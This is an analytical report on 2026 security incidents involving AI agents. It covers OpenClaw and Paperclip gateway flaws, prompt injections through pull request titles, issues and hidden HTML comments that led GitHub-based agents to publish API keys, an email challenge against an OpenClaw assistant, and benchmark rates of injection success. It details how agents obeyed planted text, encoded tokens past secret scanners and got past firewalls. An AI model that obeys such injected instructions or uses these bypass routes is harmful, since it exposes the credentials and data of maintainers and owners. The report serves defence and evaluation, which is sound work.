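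#### A link that sent the token away

On 1 February a researcher at the security company depthfirst described an attack that needed one click from the owner. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) locates the weakness in the control panel, which could take the address of its gateway from the link that opened it. The panel saved this address, immediately connected to it and sent it the owner's login token. If the link named the attacker's server, the attacker received the token.

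The attacker's web page could use the stolen token even if the gateway accepted only local connections, because the page ran in the owner's own browser. Browsers let a web page open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to a program on the same computer. They leave it to that program to check which site the page came from, and OpenClaw's gateway did not.

The token carried administrator permissions, so the page could use it to turn off the requirement that the owner confirm dangerous commands, move the agent's commands out of their container, and run any command on the machine. The attacker did not have to persuade the model. The safeguards against a misled agent were gateway settings that anyone with the token could change.

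The fix added a dialog in which the owner must confirm before the panel connects to a new gateway. GitLab's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026), an entry in a public security advisory database, lists versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. Updating doesn't cancel a token that has already leaked, so depthfirst also told owners who suspected a leak to replace their tokens.

#### A message handler that trusted the proxy

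The fault that O'Reilly had repaired turned up again in February in BlueBubbles, an optional plugin that connects OpenClaw to Apple's iMessage. The plugin delivers messages through a webhook, a web address to which another service sends a request whenever something happens. The webhook had a password, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), OpenClaw accepted any request from the loopback address without it. When OpenClaw ran behind a reverse proxy, this again included requests from strangers.

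The damage was more limited than in January, because an attacker could insert false iMessages and reactions but could not read the configuration. A false message could still deliver a prompt, however, so the fault let an attacker's text reach the agent. It affected only owners who had installed and enabled the plugin, and version 2026.2.12 fixed it.

O'Reilly's repair could not have prevented this because it changed the code that handles connections to the control panel, and the webhook had a separate check. A developer who fixes a false assumption in one place also needs to look for it everywhere else in the code.

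#### Forwarding headers that the gateway believed

In March the project dealt with the opposite mistake, which affected gateways whose owners had filled in the list of trusted proxies, as the January documentation advised. GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026) describes how a stranger could put a loopback address in the forwarding header, which the gateway could then accept as the request's origin. The January documentation had warned that the proxy must overwrite any forwarding header it receives, because a proxy that only adds to the header also passes on the stranger's false entry.

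Two other fixes that month concerned logins that rely on a trusted network or proxy. Owners who use Tailscale, a private network service, can let people into the control panel without a token. GitLab's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (2026) reports that the gateway also accepted logins without a token at other web addresses, where it should have required one. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) describes how an untrusted website could gain administrator access when a proxy handled the login.

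A later fault did involve a check that failed open. In the discussion thread *OpenClaw privilege-escalation bug*, Steinberger explains that the function that approves new devices was supposed to receive the requester's permissions. An earlier fix supplied them on one route but not on another, and when they were missing, the function approved the request anyway. He stresses that an attacker would already have needed access to the gateway, so a random chat message could not have exploited the fault.

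#### Other programs on the same machine

On 2 July the project published an advisory about its trusted-proxy mode, in which the reverse proxy logs people in and passes their names to the gateway in a header. The gateway accepts the name if the request comes from the proxy's address.

If the proxy runs on the same machine as OpenClaw, its requests come from 127.0.0.1, as do those from every other program there. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains that any of these programs could write the administrator's name into the header and get in. Such a request really was local, but OpenClaw treated the shared address as proof that it came from the proxy.

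This matters more on a machine that runs an agent than on most others, because an agent with a shell can start local programs. A planted instruction could in principle have made the agent send such a request to its own gateway, although the advisory doesn't report any attempt to do this. The project fixed the fault in version 2026.5.18.

### Paperclip, where every local request was the administrator's

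The same assumption caused trouble in Paperclip, an open-source platform for managing groups of AI agents that has no connection to OpenClaw. Its developers advertise it for "zero-human companies". Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* describes three flaws in the platform that Oasis Security published on 4 August 2026.

Paperclip has a mode for developers working on their own computers, in which it listens only on the loopback address and treats every request as the administrator's. Oasis got around the loopback restriction with DNS rebinding. A developer opens a page on the attacker's site. The attacker's server then stops responding, so the browser tries another address for the same site name, which the attacker has set to 127.0.0.1, the loopback address. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats Paperclip as part of the attacker's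 site, and the page can send it requests.

The page then imported an agent and started it. Paperclip lets an administrator create agents that launch a chosen program, so starting the agent ran the attacker's command on the developer's machine. Version 0.3.1 fixed this by checking the site name in each request. A request made through the attacker's site carries that site's name, so Paperclip can refuse it even though it arrives from 127.0.0.1.

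A more serious flaw affected Paperclip servers that did require a login. Anyone could register without confirming an email address and then approve their own request for a powerful, lasting API key. The key was not supposed to let its holder create a new company on the platform, but the holder could get the same result through an import, which could include an agent that ran the attacker's command. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The third flaw exposed internal data through several web addresses that had no access check. Version 2026.416.0 fixed both.

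### Whom OpenClaw trusts, and its current defaults

In January, Steinberger still presented OpenClaw as unfinished. When researchers sent him a vulnerability report, he replied that it was "a tech preview. A hobby" and invited them to contribute a fix, according to OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach*. O'Reilly, who contributed a fix, told 404 Media that Steinberger engaged immediately and took the problems seriously.

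The project has since defined more precisely what it considers a vulnerability. According to the July advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026), OpenClaw trusts logged-in operators, the plugins they install, and the intended ways of running commands on the machine. Misuse involving any of these counts as a vulnerability only if it crosses a separate boundary, such as a sandbox or an approval step. Under this rule, an operator who reads all the agent's keys in the control panel is using the product as intended.

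Sending unmasked keys to the browser is reasonable for an assistant with one owner, who can open the configuration file on his own machine anyway. But it leaves the login as the only protection for every credential the agent holds. The gateway could have masked the keys before sending the configuration, with little inconvenience to the owner. Masking would have protected them from an intruder who only requested the configuration, though not from one who could also run commands and read them from the disk.

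The current defaults are much stricter than in early January. According to OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth*, the official guide to trusted-proxy mode, a loopback request with any forwarding header no longer qualifies for the gateway's exceptions for direct local connections. In trusted-proxy mode, the gateway rejects all requests from the loopback address unless the owner has explicitly allowed them, and the set-up program's suggested answer is "No". The gateway also refuses requests in this mode if the list of proxies is empty or it can't work out which network addresses are its own.

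An owner whose proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway still has to allow loopback requests, and the guide warns that any local program can then impersonate the proxy. The guide also mentions "no-auth connections", so some way of running the gateway without a login seems to have survived the January removal or been added back since. It recommends separate gateways for people who need to keep their credentials apart, but warns that two gateways running under the same operating-system user do not protect their keys from each other's agents.

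## Pull request titles that made GitHub agents publish keys, April 2026

Many GitHub projects run an agent that reads what strangers submit and answers in public, so an attacker there may not have to find a machine that its owner has left open, as the intruders in January and March did. On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published three attacks on such agents under the name "Comment and Control". He found the first himself and worked on the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his write-up, which describes how text in pull requests, issues and comments led agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to disclose credentials.

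### Which workflows receive secrets

GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for automating work on a repository. Maintainers write a workflow, a file that lists steps and the event that starts them, such as a new pull request or issue. The steps run on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. The steps used to be fixed commands that compiled or tested the code. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of workflows now also start an agent, which may sort new issues or review pull requests.

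Many steps need credentials. Maintainers store these as secrets in the repository's settings, and the workflow file specifies which ones each step receives, often as environment variables. GitHub adds its own token, the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which lets the job read the repository and, depending on its permissions, post comments or change code. The runner holds all these credentials, including the key for the agent's model provider. It also holds the event's details, including any title and description a stranger has typed.

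GitHub does not give secrets to every workflow that an outsider can start. Outsiders cannot add a branch to someone else's repository, so they propose changes from their own copy, called a fork. GitHub restricts workflows started from forks more than those started from the repository's own branches.

| Event that starts the workflow | Who can cause it in a public repository | Can the workflow use the repository's secrets? |
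|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from the repository's own branch | People with write access | Yes |
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Anyone | No |
| `pull_request_target`, from a fork | Anyone | Yes |
| A new issue or comment | Anyone | Yes |

Maintainers are usually advised to choose `pull_request`, which withholds secrets from workflows triggered by forks, because the workflow may run the fork's code and that code could print them. But an agent without a key can't contact its model, so it can't review a stranger's pull request under that event. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) calls `pull_request_target` the natural choice for projects that want fully automated reviews of outside contributions. The maintainers who would find such an agent most useful therefore have a reason to give up that protection.

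### What each agent read and where it put the keys

Claude Code Security Review is a ready-made workflow step from Anthropic that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It copied the pull request's title directly into the model's prompt. Guan wrote a title that broke out of the task description and gave the agent commands to run. Anthropic had not limited the agent's tools, and the agent's process inherited the runner's whole environment, so the agent could list the running programs and their environment variables. It returned the list as a security finding, which the workflow posted as a comment containing the Anthropic API key and the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The list also went into the workflow's log, which few people check but an attacker can read.

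An outsider could do this only to a project that gives secrets to pull requests from forks. Guan acknowledges that GitHub doesn't do so by default, but says some projects have changed the default.

Google's Gemini CLI Action can respond to issues, and its prompt included the issue's title, description and comments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Guan added a fake trusted-content section to an issue, which overrode Gemini's safety instructions. After further requests in the comments, the agent posted its own API key as a public comment. The rule about forks didn't prevent this because issues don't come from forks.

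GitHub Copilot Agent starts work when somebody assigns it an issue, and it submits the result as a pull request. Guan hid his instructions in an HTML comment, which stays in the text of an issue but isn't displayed by GitHub. A maintainer who assigned the issue would have seen only a harmless request to debug something.

The attack got past three safeguards that GitHub had added to Copilot beyond the model's training and prompt. The first removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell, but the shell could still read them in the environments of the program that had started it and a server that supplied the agent with tools. The second scanned outgoing code for tokens, but missed them because the agent had encoded the text. The third was a firewall that blocked most of the internet but had to allow access to GitHub, where the agent delivers its work. The agent committed a 158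 KB file to its pull request, and Guan downloaded and decoded it. The file contained four credentials, including the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, a token for Copilot's own service and a personal access token.

Guan demonstrated that each attack works but gives no success rates.

### GitHub carried the request in and the key out

A runner has no public web page or login that a stranger could find by scanning. In these attacks, GitHub's ordinary functions delivered the attacker's text to the agent as part of the event and published the agent's answer where the attacker could read it. Guan therefore didn't need a "command and control" server, which attackers usually use to direct hijacked machines and collect what they steal. The name "Comment and Control" is a pun on that term.

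An agent that answers strangers in public meets two of the three conditions for disclosure as soon as the maintainers install it, because it reads attackers' text and can post replies publicly. The maintainers can control only the third condition, the agent's access to a key. The attacks on Claude and Gemini also started without any action by the victim, whereas many earlier prompt injections started only when a user asked a model to read a certain page.

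Using GitHub has some disadvantages for the attacker. The request stays on record under an account name, and a key in a public comment is visible to other thieves and to the maintainers, who can revoke it. A key in the log or the encoded file attracts less attention.

Many projects use agents in this way. Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files in September 2026 that referred to Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose agent for GitHub, along with 2,200 for OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 for Google's. These counts include both safe and unsafe set-ups. Wang and colleagues analysed 13,392 workflows with agents or other AI steps and confirmed 496 cases in which an outsider could exploit one. They counted lesser harms too, such as making an agent apply the wrong label, so fewer of these workflows would have exposed a key. They also examined 1,033 ready-made workflow steps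 in the AI category and found that only 21 had an explicit setting for who may start them.

People have tried such attacks on real projects. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a search of about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to agents. The search found 43 attacks, 19 of which sought secrets. Some may be the work of researchers, since six sent their data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. In July 2026 somebody filed a plausible bug report in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, with a hidden comment addressed to the agent that looks for duplicate issues. The comment named the agent's actual shell tool and told the agent to store the `GITHUB_TOKEN` in encoded form where a later step might print it.

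When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. The replay cannot show whether any real project lost a key. The search also covered only hidden text, so it would have missed Guan's attack on Claude, where the instructions were visible in the title.

### Bounties, but no advisories

Guan reported the Claude flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, learned that it could, and raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. In November it paid Guan $100. It also blocked the command he had used to list running programs and added security advice to the documentation. Anthropic explained that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

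Google paid $1,337. GitHub at first closed the Copilot report, saying the issue was known, posed no significant risk and couldn't be reproduced. Guan replied with Copilot code that listed credentials to remove from the shell, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent such a theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, but still described the exposure as a known "architectural limitation" that it was working to reduce.

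The Next Web reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or requested a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Scanners use these identifiers to warn people about outdated software, so maintainers whose workflows are set to use an older version of one of these tools may never learn about the flaw. The Next Web suggests that companies have no established procedure for disclosing prompt injection, which is partly a property of the model. But the flaws also had conventional parts that an advisory could have described, such as a shell that could read the credentials of neighbouring programs, so the lack of a procedure doesn't fully explain the silence.

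Guan's main objection to the fixes was that they barely changed what the agents could do. Anthropic blocked one command, but he pointed out that the same information was available by other means. Google added warnings to Gemini's system prompt but left the agent with the same tools, he told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). He believed the attack on Claude would still work with different wording, although he had not attempted a full bypass.

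Anthropic's statement gives fair warning that its tool is safe only with trusted authors. But maintainers have most reason to check a pull request for vulnerabilities when they don't know who sent it, which limits the tool's usefulness to them.

### What has changed since the disclosure

GitHub has closed the route Guan used to attack Copilot. In *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot cloud agent* (June 2026 or earlier), GitHub says it removes HTML comments from issues before the agent receives them. Only people with write access can start the agent, and it never sees comments from anyone else. A stranger can still write the visible text of an issue that a maintainer then assigns to the agent. None of the listed safeguards changes which programs on the runner can read the credentials.

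Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked Claude Code Action in Anthropic's own repository to steal secrets. Anthropic fixed each flaw he found and paid him for it, and he used each fix to work out where to look next. His last method recovered secrets without contacting an outside server or leaving anything in the logs. Microsoft's threat researchers separately found that the same tool could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content.

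Meged thinks that paying for flaws one at a time encourages a company to treat the matter as closed after each payment. In his account, the harness approves a command because it looks safe and publishes the output by default. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they release the secret. Google did publish an advisory, with the maximum severity score of 10, that covered one of his findings in Gemini CLI. The tool had failed to enforce a restriction its operator had configured.

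Models have become better at ignoring instructions in the text of a pull request or issue. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times against real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories. All such attacks failed against three Claude models, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but one in four worked on each of two lighter Gemini models. Five failures in a row are weak evidence of resistance, because an attack that succeeds 40% of the time would still fail five times in a row about 8% of the time.

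The models did much worse when the attacker put the instructions in a file. Coding agents look for a project's instructions in a file with a particular name, such as `CLAUDE.md`. If a pull request adds such a file and the workflow downloads the proposed changes before it starts the agent, the agent loads the attacker's text as the project's own instructions. Isbarov and colleagues delivered two attacks this way, and both worked on seven of the nine models. Limiting what an agent can reach is therefore still necessary, even if the model gets better at resisting instructions in titles and comments.

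### Four repairs, applied to the three attacks

#### Withholding secrets from the runner

Guan could not have stolen any secrets if the maintainers had kept them all out of workflows that outsiders can start, but Claude and Gemini each needed a key for their model to work. Maintainers can withhold every secret except that key, though an attacker could still steal it, or they can use a credential broker, which adds the key to requests without giving the agent access to it.

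Hiding a key from an agent's shell can still leave it exposed if it remains elsewhere on the same runner. Copilot's filter failed because the shell could read its parent program's environment. Isbarov and colleagues found the same weakness in Gemini CLI, which removes its API key from the environment of the programs it starts. They used a planted instruction file to get the agent to recover the key from the parent program in all five runs.

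They also found a copy of the `GITHUB_TOKEN` that many maintainers probably don't know about. The standard step that downloads a repository to the runner saves the token in a settings file, where the agent can read it. Adding one line to the workflow file stops the step from saving the token.

#### Read-only tokens

A read-only `GITHUB_TOKEN` would have limited what Guan could do with that token, but it would not have protected the Anthropic and Gemini API keys. It would also have stopped Claude's workflow and Gemini from posting comments, which requires write permission. The keys could then no longer have leaked through comments, the most visible route, but they could still have leaked through the log, and the agents would have lost the feature people install them for.

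A read-only token may still give an agent access to too much data. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) describes an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows that the company Noma Security disclosed in July. The vulnerable workflow could read all of an organisation's repositories, and an issue in a public repository led the agent to disclose data from a private one. A token restricted to one public repository would have exposed only data that was already public.

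#### Human approval for outside contributors

A maintainer who had to approve each run might have spotted the attack on Claude from its odd title. But once a run is approved, the agent is as exposed as before, as Isbarov and colleagues point out. In the attack on Copilot, a person had to start the agent but couldn't see the instructions. Approval therefore works better if the maintainer and the agent see the same text. When Nakibly and Babo removed the HTML comments from the 43 attacks they had found, none succeeded.

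A project can also let the agent respond only to a list of trusted contributors, instead of approving each run. A stranger could then no longer carry out any of the three attacks, provided that the rule for Copilot covers who wrote the issue as well as who assigned it. However, newcomers would get no automated review.

#### Restricting what the agent may post

An agent that sorts issues only has to choose labels from a fixed list, so a script can discard any other answer. This check would have stopped Gemini from publishing its key, as long as the log didn't record the rejected answer. But a security reviewer has to explain its findings in free text, and Copilot has to write files. For these agents, the project can only search the output for secrets. GitHub's scanner did this without success.

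An agent that isn't allowed to merge code can also still publish keys. Isbarov and colleagues tested this restriction and several other defences against nine attacks, four of which stole credentials, and checked whether the agent could still do five ordinary reviewing tasks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks that still worked (of 5) | Credential thefts that still worked (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 |
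| Not saving the `GITHUB_TOKEN` on the runner | 5 | 1 |
| Restricting the agent's tools, including its shell | 4 | 0 |
| Removing Markdown files such as `CLAUDE.md` from the download | 4 | 1 |
| Responding only to trusted contributors | 4 | 0 |
| Letting the agent comment but not merge | 4 | 4 |

The result for trusted contributors was certain in advance, because all the attacks came from people who weren't on the list. The result for restricted tools supports Guan's recommendation to give each agent only the tools its task requires. An agent that reviews code usually doesn't need a shell, but Copilot would be much less useful without one because it has to run the code it writes to check whether it works.

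## The email challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address, posted it on the forum Hacker News and invited readers to try to make the agent reveal a file of secrets. About 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails, and none of them got the file. By contrast, Guan's attacks on GitHub had needed only a little planted text.

The agent, an OpenClaw assistant named Fiu, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. It could read `secrets.env`, the kind of file where developers store keys for a program to load. The challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026), allowed any language, encoding or deception in an email but ruled out attacks on the server. The prize grew to $1,000 as sponsors joined.

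All three conditions for disclosure held: strangers' text reached Fiu, Fiu could read the file, and it could send email. Irarrázaval had told it to send nothing without his approval, but no software enforced that. In about fifteen lines of security instructions, he told Fiu never to reveal, quote or paraphrase the file or any other credential. He also told it never to run commands, change its own configuration files or send data elsewhere because of something in an email.

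### What people sent and how Fiu responded

In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders after three days. Some senders posed as auditors or incident responders, and one claimed to be Fiu writing from the future. Another sent 20 variations in four minutes. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions failed at once. Fake support tickets and impersonations of authority also failed. Irarrázaval thought these came closer but doesn't explain how he judged that.

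Google suspended Fiu's email account for three days because the traffic set off its fraud detection. Running the model had cost $200 by the time of Irarrázaval's write-up on 20 February. Willison (2026) gives later totals of 6,000 attempts and $500 in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. If both cost figures are running totals, the last 2,000 emails cost about 15 cents each, compared with about 5 cents each for the first 4,000. Neither account explains the increase.

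After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began to skip messages that looked like earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a "coordinated security exercise". When somebody congratulated it on reaching the top of Hacker News, it replied that the compliment might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets.

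Irarrázaval concluded that simple instructions work. The challenge can't establish that, because he didn't also test an assistant without them. He also credits the model and suspects a smaller one would have done worse.

### How low a leak rate the result supports

Suppose that every email has the same probability *p* of extracting the file, and that the emails don't affect one another. The probability that *n* emails all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is so high that this probability is below 5%, an unbroken run of failures would be surprising. The highest value of *p* that passes this test is the 95% upper bound, which comes from solving:

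(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small *p*, the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For 6,000 failures, *p* is about 3/6,000, or one success in 2,000 emails (0.05%).

The true rate could be much lower, or zero. But anyone who wants to rely on the result should consider what would happen if the rate were at the upper bound.

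| Hostile emails received | Probability of at least one leak, at 0.05% per email |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

The bound also depends on what counts as one attempt. A person who sends the same idea in three wordings has arguably made one attempt. If each of the 2,000 participants counts once, the upper bound is 0.15% per attacker, and 1,000 similar attackers would have up to a 78% chance of at least one success.

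### Why the emails were not independent attempts

Fiu read its mail in batches, at first every hour and later every three hours. A forged support ticket that asks for `secrets.env` is much easier to recognise among dozens of cruder requests for the same file, and an ordinary inbox doesn't usually contain so many obvious attacks. Hourly checks over the first three days would have come to 72, with about 55 emails each. If each check counts as one attempt, 72 failures only support an upper bound of about 4% on the success rate per check.

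Fiu's memory also carried over between emails, so once it had recorded that it was probably the subject of an exercise, later senders faced a more suspicious agent than the first ones had. The figure of 6,000 counts every email sent, including those Fiu skipped, which were hardly attempts, so it overstates how many the model considered.

Memory can also help an attacker. IronCore Labs, a security vendor, sent malicious emails to an OpenClaw assistant running on GPT-5.4. The attacks failed, but the assistant copied parts of the emails into its daily memory files, sometimes word for word. It could later mistake these passages for its own notes, so a failed email could make a later one more likely to succeed.

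The participants learned very little from their failures. Irarrázaval couldn't afford to have Fiu answer everyone, so a failed email usually produced only an entry in a public log with the sender and the time. Participants sent three emails each on average. Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once, but his challenge barely tested patient attackers.

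A large number of attacks may also rely on only a few ideas. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, and the researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection. They then tried three new attacks on both copies. The most effective one hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a working trick tends to reword it. Two thousand people probably have more ideas than one tool, but many of them will have thought of the same ones.

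Fiu also had little work to do besides receiving attacks. An assistant that distrusts every email would score perfectly in this challenge but be useless to its owner. The same article describes a similar problem with PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own training method did, but the agent it protected finished only 16% of its users' tasks. Irarrázaval didn't measure how well Fiu handled legitimate requests.

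### Tests in which OpenClaw gave way

Around the same time, other people got OpenClaw to disclose information quite easily. The developer Lucas Valbuena tested it with ZeroLeaks, a tool that tries to extract an agent's instructions and inject new ones. The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* reports scores of 2 out of 100 with Gemini 3 Pro, 4 with Codex 5.1 Max and 39 with Opus 4.5. With Gemini, 91% of the injections worked, and ZeroLeaks extracted the system prompt on the first try. The scores are useful for comparing models because the harness stayed the same. But Valbuena was extracting system prompts, tool settings and memory files, and there is no sign that anyone had told the agent to keep them secret.

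The software company Infinum sent its requests through the assistant's own chat. Infinum's *MoltBot* reports that the agent refused to read the `.env` file that stored its API keys, but when asked would list its environment variables, which included the same keys. The agent seems to have refused an action that looked suspicious without protecting the keys themselves. Fiu's instructions were broader, covering any credential and also prohibiting it from running commands from emails. Infinum doesn't name the model or say how often it tried.

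Two demonstrations also used email. In January 2026 Matvey Kukuy, who runs the AI security company Archestra, emailed a prompt injection to an OpenClaw assistant, asked the assistant to check its mail and received a private key from its machine. Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* describes a similar attack by the company's engineer Luca Beurer-Kellner, who used an email to extract data through the assistant's access to a mailbox. Both men work for companies that sell security products. A single success shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it works.

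| Test | Model | Instructions to protect the data | Attacker's position | Outlet | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackMyClaw | Opus 4.6 | About fifteen lines, naming the file | Stranger sending email, with few replies | An email Fiu was told not to send | Many attempts, but not independent; organiser's own account |
| ZeroLeaks | Three models, including Opus 4.5 | None reported | In conversation with the agent | The agent's reply | Comparable scores, but for prompts and files instead of a guarded key |
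| Infinum | Not named | OpenClaw's default caution | In the owner's chat | The agent's reply | Weak on frequency; no number of trials |
| Kukuy | Not known | Not known | Sender of the email and operator of the agent | The agent's reply | One demonstration |

The attacker's position probably explains much of the difference. Valbuena and Infinum were talking to the agent, so they received anything it disclosed and could change their approach after each answer. Kukuy wrote the malicious email but also told the agent to read it. Participants in the challenge had to persuade Fiu to open the file and to break a separate rule by sending the contents, usually without seeing what the last attempt had done.

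As far as is known, none of these tests used the same model as the challenge. *Your Agent, Their Asset*, by Wang, Tu and colleagues, did test Opus 4.6 and three other models on a live OpenClaw assistant, using 88 attack cases in 12 scenarios that included credential theft. Even on the strongest model, the attacks more than tripled the success rate, and none of the defences they tried removed the risk entirely. These results are better evidence than the single demonstrations, and they make it hard to treat the challenge as proof that secrets are safe in OpenClaw with Opus 4.6.

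### Measured success rates, for one attempt and for many

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models against attacks, ran the largest public test with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To count as a success, an attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of its final answer. Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

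At 0.5%, 6,000 attempts would produce about 30 successes. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, and the conditions were also very different. Gray Swan's participants could read the preceding conversation, knew exactly which action the agent had to take and saw how it responded. They made an average of 585 attempts each. The harmful actions were also close to the agent's ordinary work, such as marking an important email as read, whereas sending a stranger a file of passwords looks wrong in almost any context. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent.

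Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so the attackers did not run out of working ideas. A few people found the attacks that worked most widely across scenarios and models. One participant supplied all 63 variants of a template that presents the conversation as a simulation, and this template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A challenge that attracts thousands of people can still lack anyone who would find such a template.

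Developers publish system cards that describe how they tested a new model and what they measured. Fiu used Opus 4.6, and some of the tests in Anthropic's card for that model use an adaptive attacker, a program that refines its injections after seeing how a model reacts. The table combines these results with those from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, published in July 2026. All the models used extended thinking, which means they reasoned before acting, and Anthropic tested its own models without the additional filters in its products.

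| Model and test | Success per attempt | Success within many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, web browsing | 0.29% | 2.06% of scenarios within 10 |
| Opus 4.6, tool use | Not given in figures | 21.7% within 100 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
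| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 |

In tests of the same model that resisted the 6,000 emails, attack success rates ranged from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the task and the attacker. The tool-use test most resembles the work of an email assistant like Fiu, and in it an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded about a fifth of the time. That attacker could choose from injections that had already worked on several models, an advantage few of the people emailing Fiu would have had.

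These figures can also be used to check the assumption that attempts are independent. If 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol each had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20%. Some scenarios are evidently much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one raise the chance of success less than the formula predicts. The calculation for 1,000 hostile emails could overstate the risk for the same reason. It could also understate the risk, because Fiu was unusually suspicious.

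A model that resists every attack in one test can also fail against a stronger attacker. In Anthropic's original computer-use test, attacks on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had a 0% success rate, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, which succeeded against both models in 78.6% of scenarios. The original result was therefore partly due to the first attacker's weakness. Anthropic cautions that the stronger attacker was optimised against Claude in simplified scenarios, and that real attacks would probably succeed less often.

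Results from different dates may not be comparable even when they share a benchmark's name. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers given 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 63% of cases on a Gray Swan benchmark. Three months later, Anthropic's card gave 16.5% for the same model without extended thinking. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors in the meantime, and the new figure covers only indirect injection.

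### How far an operator can rely on the model

Training has made current models much harder to hijack. In Anthropic's browser test, attackers given ten attempts succeeded in 18.8% of scenarios against Opus 4.5 and 2.1% against Opus 4.6. Willison, who has warned about prompt injection for years, thinks the laboratories' efforts "do appear effective". Willison (2026) also quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who was more excited about Opus 5's resistance to injection than about its other scores. Developers' tests usually give attackers many attempts and more information than they would have in practice, so most casual attacks on a good model should fail, as they did against Fiu.

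Additional filters also help. Anthropic's browser products can inspect incoming text for injections and separately block dangerous actions. With both in place, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, although attackers had ten attempts at each. By the rule of three, zero in 129 is compatible with success in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, and attackers can look for different ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents the result as a possible solution, but PromptArmor, which demonstrated the attack on Antigravity, claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks still work on leading models from every provider.

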